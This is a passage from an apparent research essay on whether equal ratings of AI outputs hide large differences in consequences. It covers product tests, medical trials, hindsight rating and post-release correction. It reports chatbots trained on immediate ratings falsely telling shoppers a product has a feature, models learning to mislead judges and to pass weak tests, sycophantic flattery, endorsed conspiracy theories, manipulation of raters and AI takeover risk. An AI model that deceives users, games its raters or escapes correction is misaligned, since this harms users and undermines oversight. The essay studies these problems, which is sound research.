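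The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes had no significant effect by either method. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right in about 79% of cases. The cases relevant to ties are those where the early data showed no significant effect. About 86.5% of the groups had no significant predicted effect, but only about 79% had no significant effect at 63 days. So at least one in twelve or so of the groups that looked neutral after two weeks had a significant effect after two months, which is at least 7.5% of all groups. (These shares also imply agreement of at most 92.5%, so the 95% seems slightly too high.) Some of the later effects must be flukes, and a significant effect needn't be large. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gaps between prediction and result averaged about zero, but very large gaps were more common than in a bell curve.

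Sigerson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants did not think it was a common problem for changes to help at first and do harm later, and they thought that published work exaggerates such reversals because they make better stories. Researchers at Microsoft had looked for an experiment whose effect was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, but found none.

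Many of the exceptions concern content quality. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's.

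A reversal of this kind corresponds to an inversion, since the early result favours the worse option. The workshop's main finding doesn't cover the equivalent of a tie, which is a change that seems to do nothing at first but has a large effect later. The participants did agree that effects can grow. On the music service Pandora, the effect of playing more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad tests early and reserve the longest tests for their most important changes, so they are unlikely to keep studying a change that seems to make no difference. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

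Early data can be enough to predict a long-term outcome, but someone has to know how to interpret them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared methods of choosing which customers to target and checked them against revenue after 18 months. One method used a surrogate index, which estimates long-term effects from early data. From the second month on, its estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the real long-term effect. But choosing customers by their raw revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. The index used past data on long-term outcomes, which a rater comparing two answers usually doesn't have.

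The product tests therefore support the reply for everyday ties. If chatbot answers are like film recommendations, in that each one matters little and users soon leave a bad service, two answers that do equally well at first will mostly do about equally well later. The tests provide less evidence about the losses in the second row of the table. The companies measured viewing, visits and revenue among their own users, so a harm to someone else, or one that affects a single user in a million, would barely change the averages.

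### Heart drugs and cancer trials

A well-known case of a misleading early sign comes from medicine. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether those drugs also prevent deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%). Only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

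Two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased patients' risk of death. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on either drug died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

This was an inversion if judged by extra heartbeats, since the drugs looked better but were worse. It was closer to a tie if judged by nonfatal problems such as fainting, angina and further heart attacks, which were about equally common with and without the drugs. A doctor could hardly have discovered the harm by counting deaths. Among twenty such patients, one would expect about 1.5 deaths if all took the drugs and 0.6 if all took placebo, a gap that chance could easily produce or conceal.

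CAST shows that experts can be badly wrong about an early sign they have good reason to trust. We can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because the trial is famous for its surprising result. That result also may not apply to most heart patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have overgeneralized a finding about one high-risk group to many conditions that the trial didn't study.

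Cancer research gives a better idea of how often large differences are hidden, because many trials have recorded both an early sign and the final outcome. The early sign is usually progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and the outcome that matters more is overall survival. Researchers collect trials of similar treatments and check whether those with larger effects on progression also had larger effects on survival.

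The link between early signs and survival is often weak. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, a review from October 2026, cites an assessment of 15 such analyses by the US drug regulator, the FDA, only one of which found a strong link. It also reports that the FDA approved cancer drugs 194 times between 1992 and 2019 based on early signs, and that most of these approvals still lack confirmation from survival or from patients' own reports. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites a review in which only 14% of such approvals were followed by evidence of longer survival. The drugs in the other 86% may still have a benefit that no one has shown.

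In some cancers, a treatment's effect on progression predicts its effect on survival fairly well, and these cases are more useful for thinking about ties. The standard measure of this is R², the share of the variation in survival effects that progression effects account for. Treatments that tie on progression can still differ in their effects on survival because of the remaining variation. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the standard deviation of survival effects among tied treatments is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation among all treatments.

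| Type of cancer | R² | Spread left among tied treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced prostate cancer, first method | 0.78 | 47% |
| Advanced prostate cancer, second method | 0.65 | 59% |
| Cancer with few metastases | 0.64 | 60% |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.56 | 66% |

The prostate figures come from eleven trials in *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, which concludes that the early sign is valid. The leukaemia figure comes from *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, and the remaining figure is the October review's own result. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments calls an early sign highly reliable if the correlation is at least 0.85, allowing for statistical error. At a correlation of 0.85, R² is 0.72, and 53% of the spread remains after accounting for the early sign.

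So a regulator can accept an early sign even when options that tie on it could still differ a lot. The percentages probably overstate the problem, because some of the leftover spread is noise from small trials, and patients whose cancer grows may switch to other treatments that blur the effect on survival. The spread is also moderate to begin with, because cancer drugs that reach a large trial have passed many earlier checks. None of these figures describes a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases.

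Neither the product tests nor the medical trials had people compare two AI outputs. But they suggest that the reply holds up well where people have seen many similar cases through to the end and learned which early signs to trust, and less well where people trust an early sign because of a plausible theory of cause and effect, as they did with extra heartbeats. AI ratings include both kinds of case. Raters have read clumsy sentences all their lives, but they have very little experience of what happens a year after an agent changes a company's access rules.

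### A chatbot tutor

An experiment in a Turkish high school comes closer to AI ratings. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes help with mathematics from OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam question closely resembled one practice problem.

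The classes differed only in the practice period. Some used their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, instructed to help with the problem. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. Its instructions were to give hints but never the full answer, and they included the correct solution and common student mistakes.

After each exam, the researchers asked the students how much they had learned, how well they had done, and how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports the answers in detail.

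| Compared with textbooks only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score | 17% lower | No significant difference |
| How much students thought they had learned | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| How well students thought they had done | No significant difference | Higher |
| Exam time they would trade for AI help | 2.2 minutes more | 3.7 minutes more |

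Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam, but on average they did not report learning less or doing worse, which looks like a tie with a real difference behind it. The last row looks more like an inversion, because the GPT Base students were keener on AI help than those who had never had it. If a developer had collected feedback in this school, the result would have depended on which of these questions they asked.

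GPT Base's mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, but students did no worse on exam questions that matched the problems where it made more errors of logic. Students mostly typed in the question or asked for the answer, so they missed the practice. Someone rating the replies one by one could have checked the algebra, but the replies wouldn't have shown that students were missing practice.

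The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about rating ties. Each class used only one version, so no student tried two and called them equal. The "tie" is between the average answers of different classes, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that they are equal. Exam scores fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. Based on the reported standard errors, the change in how much students thought they had learned could be anywhere from a drop of 0.24 to a rise of 0.08 on a roughly comparable scale, so students may have noticed much of the loss. Their judgment of how well they had done is better evidence of a tie, with a range from −0.17 to +0.13. Both ranges would probably be wider if they accounted for classmates tending to give similar answers.

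The students were also users, who may judge less carefully than trained raters. An experienced teacher who read the transcripts might well have preferred GPT Tutor, whose hints came from teachers. So the experiment shows that the people a system is meant to help can miss a loss that shows up on an exam the same day, but not that expert raters would miss it too.

However, the loss wasn't rare. It was the average result for everyone who had GPT Base, so it is closer to the first row of the opening table, with a modest loss in every case, than to the second. It may not be limited to this school either, since *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people do worse on their own after using AI.

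### Whether unseen effects cancel out

In a more philosophical version of the reply, every choice has large effects that nobody foresees, but we may ignore them because they are as likely to be good as bad. Philosophers have debated this under the name *cluelessness*. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea what the overall consequences of our actions will be, which is a problem for any theory that judges actions by their consequences. Greaves answered him in *Cluelessness* in 2016.

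Greaves rejects the idea that the unseen effects cancel out. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, the two of you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is then a consequence of your stopping. The good and bad effects partly offset each other, but the size of their sum tends to grow with the square root of their number, as with the randomly rounded invoices. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if that sum were smaller than the value of helping her across the road.

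According to Greaves, the effects you can't foresee cancel only in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her, and each story about helping has an equally plausible counterpart about not helping. If you give both the same probability, the unforeseen effects add nothing to the expected difference between the two actions, so you can decide by the effects you can foresee.

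This relies on the principle of indifference, which also came up in the dispute over counting aims. Lenman rejects the principle because, as with the die, its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves replies that this objection refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Nobody gives up indifference entirely. We all expect a coin we know nothing about to land heads half the time, and the statistics behind medical trials start from similar assumptions.

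Greaves calls cases like the old lady's *simple* cluelessness. In *complex* cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that the unseen effects of one option are systematically better, others to think that they are systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets, which save children from malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we aren't justified in treating them as balanced. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

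If Greaves is right about the simple cases, a rater comparing two letters that differ only by a synonym can reasonably call them equal. Either word might set off a terrible chain of events, but the rater has no more reason to expect that from one than from the other. The choice between "take an aspirin" and "see a doctor" is more like the bednets case. Different reasons favor each answer, so a rater who marks them as equal hasn't shown that their unseen effects balance.

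Even in a simple case, the rater's indifference only describes what the rater knows. It doesn't describe how training chooses. Let T be +1 if training favours option A and −1 if it favours B. On average, the options that training favours are better than the others by

average of T × D

If D averages zero and T is unrelated to D, this is also zero, and the tie-break is harmless on average. If T and D are related, it isn't zero, even when D averages zero.

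This can happen with passwords. Suppose a rater compares a string that a model wrote with a truly random one, and a coin flip decides which goes on the left. The rater has no reason to prefer left or right, and over many pairs neither side has stronger passwords. But a language model's output depends on which strings it assigns high probability, and an attacker who has the same model will guess those first, so the model's preference is bound to go with weaker passwords.

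The folder example is similar. A reward model slightly biased towards quick results would favour the agent that deletes the folder without looking for other copies, and skipping that check is rarely the safer choice. The bias can also favour the more careful agent, if what the model has learned from people leads it to reward caution. In either case, the chance of picking the worse option depends on the training process, and the fact that a rater can't tell which option is worse is no evidence that the chance is one half.

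Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable, for the purpose of deciding, if we have clear reason to think that one option makes it more likely, even if it remains very unlikely. A developer who has noticed that the model favours quick deletions has such a reason, although the rater who called the two reports equal did not.

### What a direct count would take

None of these studies estimates how many rating ties hide large differences, or how large those differences are. Few datasets record ties at all, so there is little data for such estimates.

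Checking ties at random would be a slow way to find out. Suppose a developer traced the consequences of 1,000 ties and found no large difference. By a standard rule of thumb, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 ties hide one. If such a difference were worth a million, as in the table, and training picked the worse option half the time, the average loss could be as high as 1,500 per tie. To lower that limit to 5, the developer would have to check about 300,000 ties and find no large difference.

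Checking ties where large losses are possible would be quicker. Suppose one tie in 500 involves deleting files, and all the million-point differences are among these. A rate of 1 in 10,000 overall is then 1 in 20 within the group, so a check of 100 such ties should find about five. But someone has to guess the right group in advance, and few people would have thought to include passwords before anyone had measured the ones that language models write.

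## What changes when raters see consequences before they rate

A developer could show raters what an output leads to before they rate it, instead of guessing which equally rated outputs have very different consequences. A *hindsight rating* is one that a rater gives after seeing the outcome, real or simulated. A rater who knows that the deleted folder held the only copy of a firm's accounts will no longer give that report the same score as any other.

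Real outcomes take time, and a developer can't ethically let people lose money to collect better ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model simulate what the user does next and how it turns out.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out. The guess depends partly on what the adviser said, so an adviser can get a better rating by making the user too optimistic. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues compare two averages:

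foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having the resolution that a buyer needs, and z is the buyer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things go for the buyer in state s, given what the buyer then decides. The first average uses b, the buyer's own belief, which the adviser has just influenced. The second uses P, the prediction of a *world model*, which simulates events. If the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, nothing the adviser says can change P, though the conversation still affects what the buyer decides, as advice should.

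In an invented example, a buyer needs an 8K television. The shop's records don't give the resolution of the cheapest one, and there is a 20% chance that it is 8K. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the chatbot says | Buyer's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Value on the buyer's forecast | Average value in hindsight |
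|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The resolution isn't specified" | 20% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| "It has 8K" | 95% | Buys | 0.90 | −0.60 |

Immediate ratings favour the false claim, but hindsight ratings favour the honest answer. Hindsight rating can work even if the world model is inaccurate. If the model put the chance at 40%, the purchase would be worth −0.20 and hindsight ratings would still favour the honest answer. At 60%, the purchase would look worthwhile and hindsight ratings would favour the false claim. A bad simulation can therefore train the chatbot to make false claims, but the chatbot can't change the simulated odds by persuading the buyer.

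This problem differs from partial observability, since a buyer can read every word of a conversation and still forecast badly.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the rater sees further ahead. With N steps of hindsight, the measured difference in utility between two systems is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible rewards in one step, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, the error after 30 days could be as much as 73% of the largest possible difference. After a year it could be only 2.5%. But this guarantee assumes that late effects count for little and that no single day can be worse than R allows. A backup that turns out to be missing three years later would hardly register.

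### An experiment with shopping advice

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had all the details, but the user had to ask for them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, the rater and the outcomes. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons per task and used 10,000 of them for training.

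They gave the user's decision a utility of 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test case, the buyer needed a television with 8K. Two had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying them would score 1 and 0.77 respectively. The third cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the third television had 8K, and the simulated user bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

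The results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task are below. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. The training methods are PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
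| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something unsuitable, and that on average users would have done better to leave the shop. Hindsight made the utility positive, even when the small model simulated its own outcomes. Utility remained far below 1, but some of that gap is unavoidable because none of the three options is suitable in some cases. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

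Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. In the same order, it refused 62%, 58% and 71% of questions asking for private information.

These experiments are mainly evidence of inversion, in which raters prefer the output with worse consequences. Raters who judged immediately scored a chatbot that made things up above an honest one, and training on those ratings pushed the model towards making things up.

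The study with real people comes closer to a tie. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants, who each shopped with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
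|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05. Given the reported spread and about 100 people per chatbot, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.33 in favour of the first chatbot to 0.23 in favour of the second. A developer who saw only these ratings would have had no good reason to prefer one, although one chatbot left people much worse off. Telling buyers a single fact widened the gap to more than a full point. As in the Turkish school, though, the tie is between averages from different groups of people.

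Even with hindsight, raters missed some differences. In another test case, the user wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the user bought it. A buyer who then learns only that the racks adjust will be satisfied, and won't find out that they could have saved $180. The two dishwashers still get the same rating after the purchase, because the outcome the rater saw didn't include the cheaper one.

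The researchers also checked the study's simulated rater against people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, they asked 30 people which of two shops they preferred, and the simulated rater agreed with the majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 74%. Participants also based their choices on the conversations, so this check doesn't test whether the simulator predicts outcomes well.

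### Approval without correctness

An older experiment seemed to show the same gap with human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised the judges' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training.

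| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some of its faulty programs passed every test the human judges wrote, and its code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This result supports hindsight rating, since running every test on a program is a way of seeing its consequences.

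But the experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the stories. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, and in about 86 to 88% of cases this wasn't enough to find the answer. Each trained model had learned to give the same answer, "A" or "B", almost every time and to argue for it.

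Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't rerun the human study or the other two setups, and they accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often that happens in ordinary training.

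The original setup is still a fair example of a tie. Without the story, a reward model can't identify which of two opposite answers is correct, so it scores the more persuasive one higher. The rerun restored the story, which made it possible to score the answers on correctness.

### Flattery and people outside the conversation

Hindsight is harder to apply when the consequences fall on someone else. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that take the user's side too readily. Across 11 leading models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Some participants imagined a conflict in which other people had judged the user to be wrong, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. Others discussed a conflict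 from their own lives with a chatbot.

| Experiment | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the chatbot's tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to come back for advice. In the imagined conflicts this looks like an inversion, because people preferred the reply that made them less willing to put things right. The results for real conflicts are less clear, since some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions shortly after the advice, so we don't know how many friendships suffered. They compared flattery with disapproval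 because replies meant to be neutral often seemed approving.

The friend who never gets an apology doesn't rate the chatbot. If a developer waited a month and asked only the user, the user might say that the advice was excellent and that the friend turned out to be unreasonable. To learn about the harm, the developer would have to ask the friend or simulate the friend's side.

### What a simulation leaves out

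Liang and colleagues' simulated outcomes were simple and came soon after the decision. They acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture causes and effects over a long, many-stage process. A simulator also can't reveal an effect that it doesn't model. If someone uses a password written by a language model, the simulator might well predict a successful login. To expose the weakness, the simulation would have to include an attacker who had asked the same language model for passwords. Otherwise, raters who saw the simulated outcomes would still rate the weak password and a random one the same.

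Developers can look for such gaps by comparing simulations with real records. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that simulates conversations from a written description of a user. A judge model compares these with a real conversation to identify what the simulated user got wrong, and another model revises the description. The method can repeatedly improve a simulator where records exist, but it can't reveal a kind of disaster that appears in no record.

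Real outcomes avoid some of these problems, and a developer doesn't always have to wait for them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast events that have already happened, giving it only information from before a cutoff date and scoring it by what followed. This works well for forecasts because predicting an event usually doesn't change it. Actions are harder to rate because the record only includes the results of the action taken. If an agent deleted a folder, a developer can see what happened next, but not what would have happened if the agent had checked for copies first.

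*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, combines the two approaches. It uses the real histories of about 2,000 Chinese funds and simulated investors calibrated on the behaviour of 7,199 real users. Accurate, personalised advice that followed the rules didn't necessarily bring investors proportionally better results. A rater who judged only the advice could therefore have overestimated its benefits, though this finding relies on simulated investor reactions.

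The amount of hindsight matters too. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), AI judges scored 2,849 actions by agents, first without seeing what followed and then with more and more of it. In one task, an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back. After seeing only the immediate result of each action, the judge favoured the wrong step, giving the premature storage 0.90 and opening the microwave 0.18. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 once the judge saw the mug being heated, and to 0.76 with the full record.

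Even a perfect simulator can mislead raters about rare harms if it shows them only one outcome per agent. Suppose that deleting a folder without checking saves a minute but destroys the only copy of the accounts once in 1,000 times. Raters will then prefer the quick agent in 999 of 1,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives that agent a score advantage of 6.9, however large the rare loss, because a comparison records which option won and not by how much. Two reports that tied before would now be an inversion, with the worse agent ranked higher. Unlike real experience, a simulator lets the developer run each option 1,000 times, show the rater that one run lost the accounts, and ask for a judgment of the whole set.

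### When the outcome changes the rater

A system rewarded through hindsight ratings has an incentive to influence the person who gives them. Suppose an assistant gradually persuades someone to give up their old friends and spend their evenings talking to it. A year later, they may sincerely say that their life has improved. Someone shown that future in advance might have rejected it, but the hindsight rating would be excellent. Some alignment researchers object that hindsight ratings would reward this kind of influence, which they call *subtle manipulation*.

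In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant might distort users' beliefs or substitute its judgment for theirs. Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

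In about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and often regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A hindsight rating would have caught that harm. In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money over them. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they would probably have praised Claude again if asked later. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so neither group shows how common regret is.

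The objection is weakest when the outcome is a fact that the system can't easily talk the rater out of, such as whether a television has 8K. It is stronger when the outcome is the user's own opinion of how things went.

One reply is to have someone other than the person who lived through the outcome judge it. The developer simulates what would follow from each option and shows it to a rater whom the system hasn't influenced. This rater has the information that hindsight provides but judges by present values. For this to work, the simulation has to show what happened to the user, such as who they still see and how much money they have left. If it shows only a satisfied user's report, the rater has little choice but to defer to it. The system can then once again get a better rating by influencing the user, even though the rater judges the outcome in advance. This problem is known as *hindsight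 creep*.

Present-day raters may also reject changes that the user would have good reason to welcome, and they may not understand a distant future well enough to judge it. They could instead work one year at a time, judging only whether next year's people would be fit to judge the year after. Each step is easier to assess, but small changes can add up, as with the cups of coffee.

A more drastic remedy is to keep later outcomes out of the reward altogether. The reward for each step then depends on whether a person approves it beforehand, so the system gains nothing from shaping anyone's later opinion. But that person will again rate options the same when they can't foresee the consequences.

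## Whether hidden differences can be corrected after release

Even if training settles some important ties badly, a developer can still monitor the model in use and retrain it when a harmful behavior comes to light. The only harm is then what the behavior causes before it is corrected. The amount depends on the *correction delay*, the time or number of decisions between a harmful choice and a retrained model that no longer makes it. If the delay is short and every decision is minor, raters' inability to foresee consequences may not matter much.

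### The low-stakes argument

The best form of this reply concerns what alignment researchers call *low-stakes* situations. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about how the system does on average, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The aim is to limit the total shortfall compared with a system that behaves well throughout:

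shortfall ≤ c × ρ × k × √T

T is the number of decisions so far. ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, counting everything that follows from it, if the system behaves well from then on. k is the lag, meaning the system can learn from decision t in time for decision t + k. The constant c doesn't depend on T, ρ or k.

The total shortfall can be split into the effects of individual decisions. If a well-behaved system takes over after some number of decisions, delaying the takeover by one decision changes the final result by at most ρ. Summed over all the decisions, these changes equal the total shortfall. The developer can therefore train the system on the effect of each decision separately. For some learning problems, mathematicians have proved that the total then grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of decisions. If c, ρ and k are all 1, the shortfall is at most 10 after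 100 decisions and at most 100 after 10,000, so the maximum average per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

If this argument is right, nobody has to anticipate new situations. An agent may mishandle an unfamiliar kind of folder for a while, but retraining on those cases will improve it, and each mistake does little harm in the meantime.

The proofs cover only *convex* losses, which are bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex. Supporters reply that whatever makes a good solution hard to find would also limit the well-behaved system in the comparison, and that experiments so far broadly fit the theory. Correction after release also requires that the system can't corrupt its own training or seize resources faster than people can retrain it.

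For hidden differences, the formula's most important assumption is that the developer has an objective that scores decisions by their real effects. More ratings won't provide one if raters can't tell the options apart. The formula also assumes that scores arrive promptly. The lag k covers the time needed for retraining, but people may not notice a missing backup for years.

Supporters of the argument accept that the best decision can depend on facts that nobody learns until much later. They therefore require only that the system do as well as a well-behaved system could expect to do at the time. An agent that searched properly for copies before deleting what turned out to be the only backup would meet that standard, even though the accounts were lost.

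They also accept that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even in a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, AI systems could do great damage if people understood none of the steps. Each decision would do little harm, as the argument requires, but people would have no reason to rate any of them badly.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and a bad one costs at most $1. A flaw that spoils every decision would cost up to $1 million if corrected after one day and up to $180 million if corrected after 180 days. If the flaw spoils only one decision in a thousand, these figures fall to $1,000 and $180,000, which a large company could easily absorb.

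The formula limits the total shortfall over the long run. If each day's decisions count as one batch and c is 1, then ρ is $1 million and k is the delay in days. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, √T is about 60. With a delay of one day, the total shortfall is at most about $60 million, less than 2% of the $3.65 billion that the system would lose if every decision went as badly as possible. With a delay of 180 days, the limit is $10.9 billion, and it would exceed the maximum possible loss for the first 89 years. For convex losses, mathematicians can prove a tighter limit, with √k in place of k. For the 180-day delay, that limit is about $811 million over ten years, or 22% of the maximum.

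Now suppose the faulty model always gets one kind of decision wrong, such as whether to delete the only copy of a bank's accounts. These decisions make up one in 100 million, and each mistake costs $1 billion and can't be undone.

| Correction delay | Most that the $1 decisions can cost | Chance of at least one $1 billion loss | Average cost of such losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1 million | 1% | $10 million |
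| 180 days | $180 million | 83% | $1.8 billion |

The formula no longer helps, because ρ has to cover the worst decision the system could make and is now $1 billion. A quick correction still helps a great deal, but only if the developer notices the fault before any accounts go missing. Otherwise, one such loss will happen, after 100 days on average, and faster retraining can only prevent the next one.

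Retraining also does not undo what the old model did. The weak passwords that language models have already written will stay in use until somebody changes them, even if the next model writes strong ones.

In the extreme case, a decision could end people's ability to correct the system. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Even if the risk is only a small fraction of that, the situation as a whole is not low-stakes, although nearly every individual decision may be.

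### Flattery and goblins

The correction delay includes the time needed to notice a fault, find its cause and remove it. OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of two corrections that went very differently.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, engineers reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could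 still reach many people in that time.

OpenAI could have avoided the delay. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. None of its release tests measured flattery. OpenAI suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

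This was an inversion, since users' feedback favoured the worse model. The other case is closer to a tie. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, and many readers would rate the answer the same without it.

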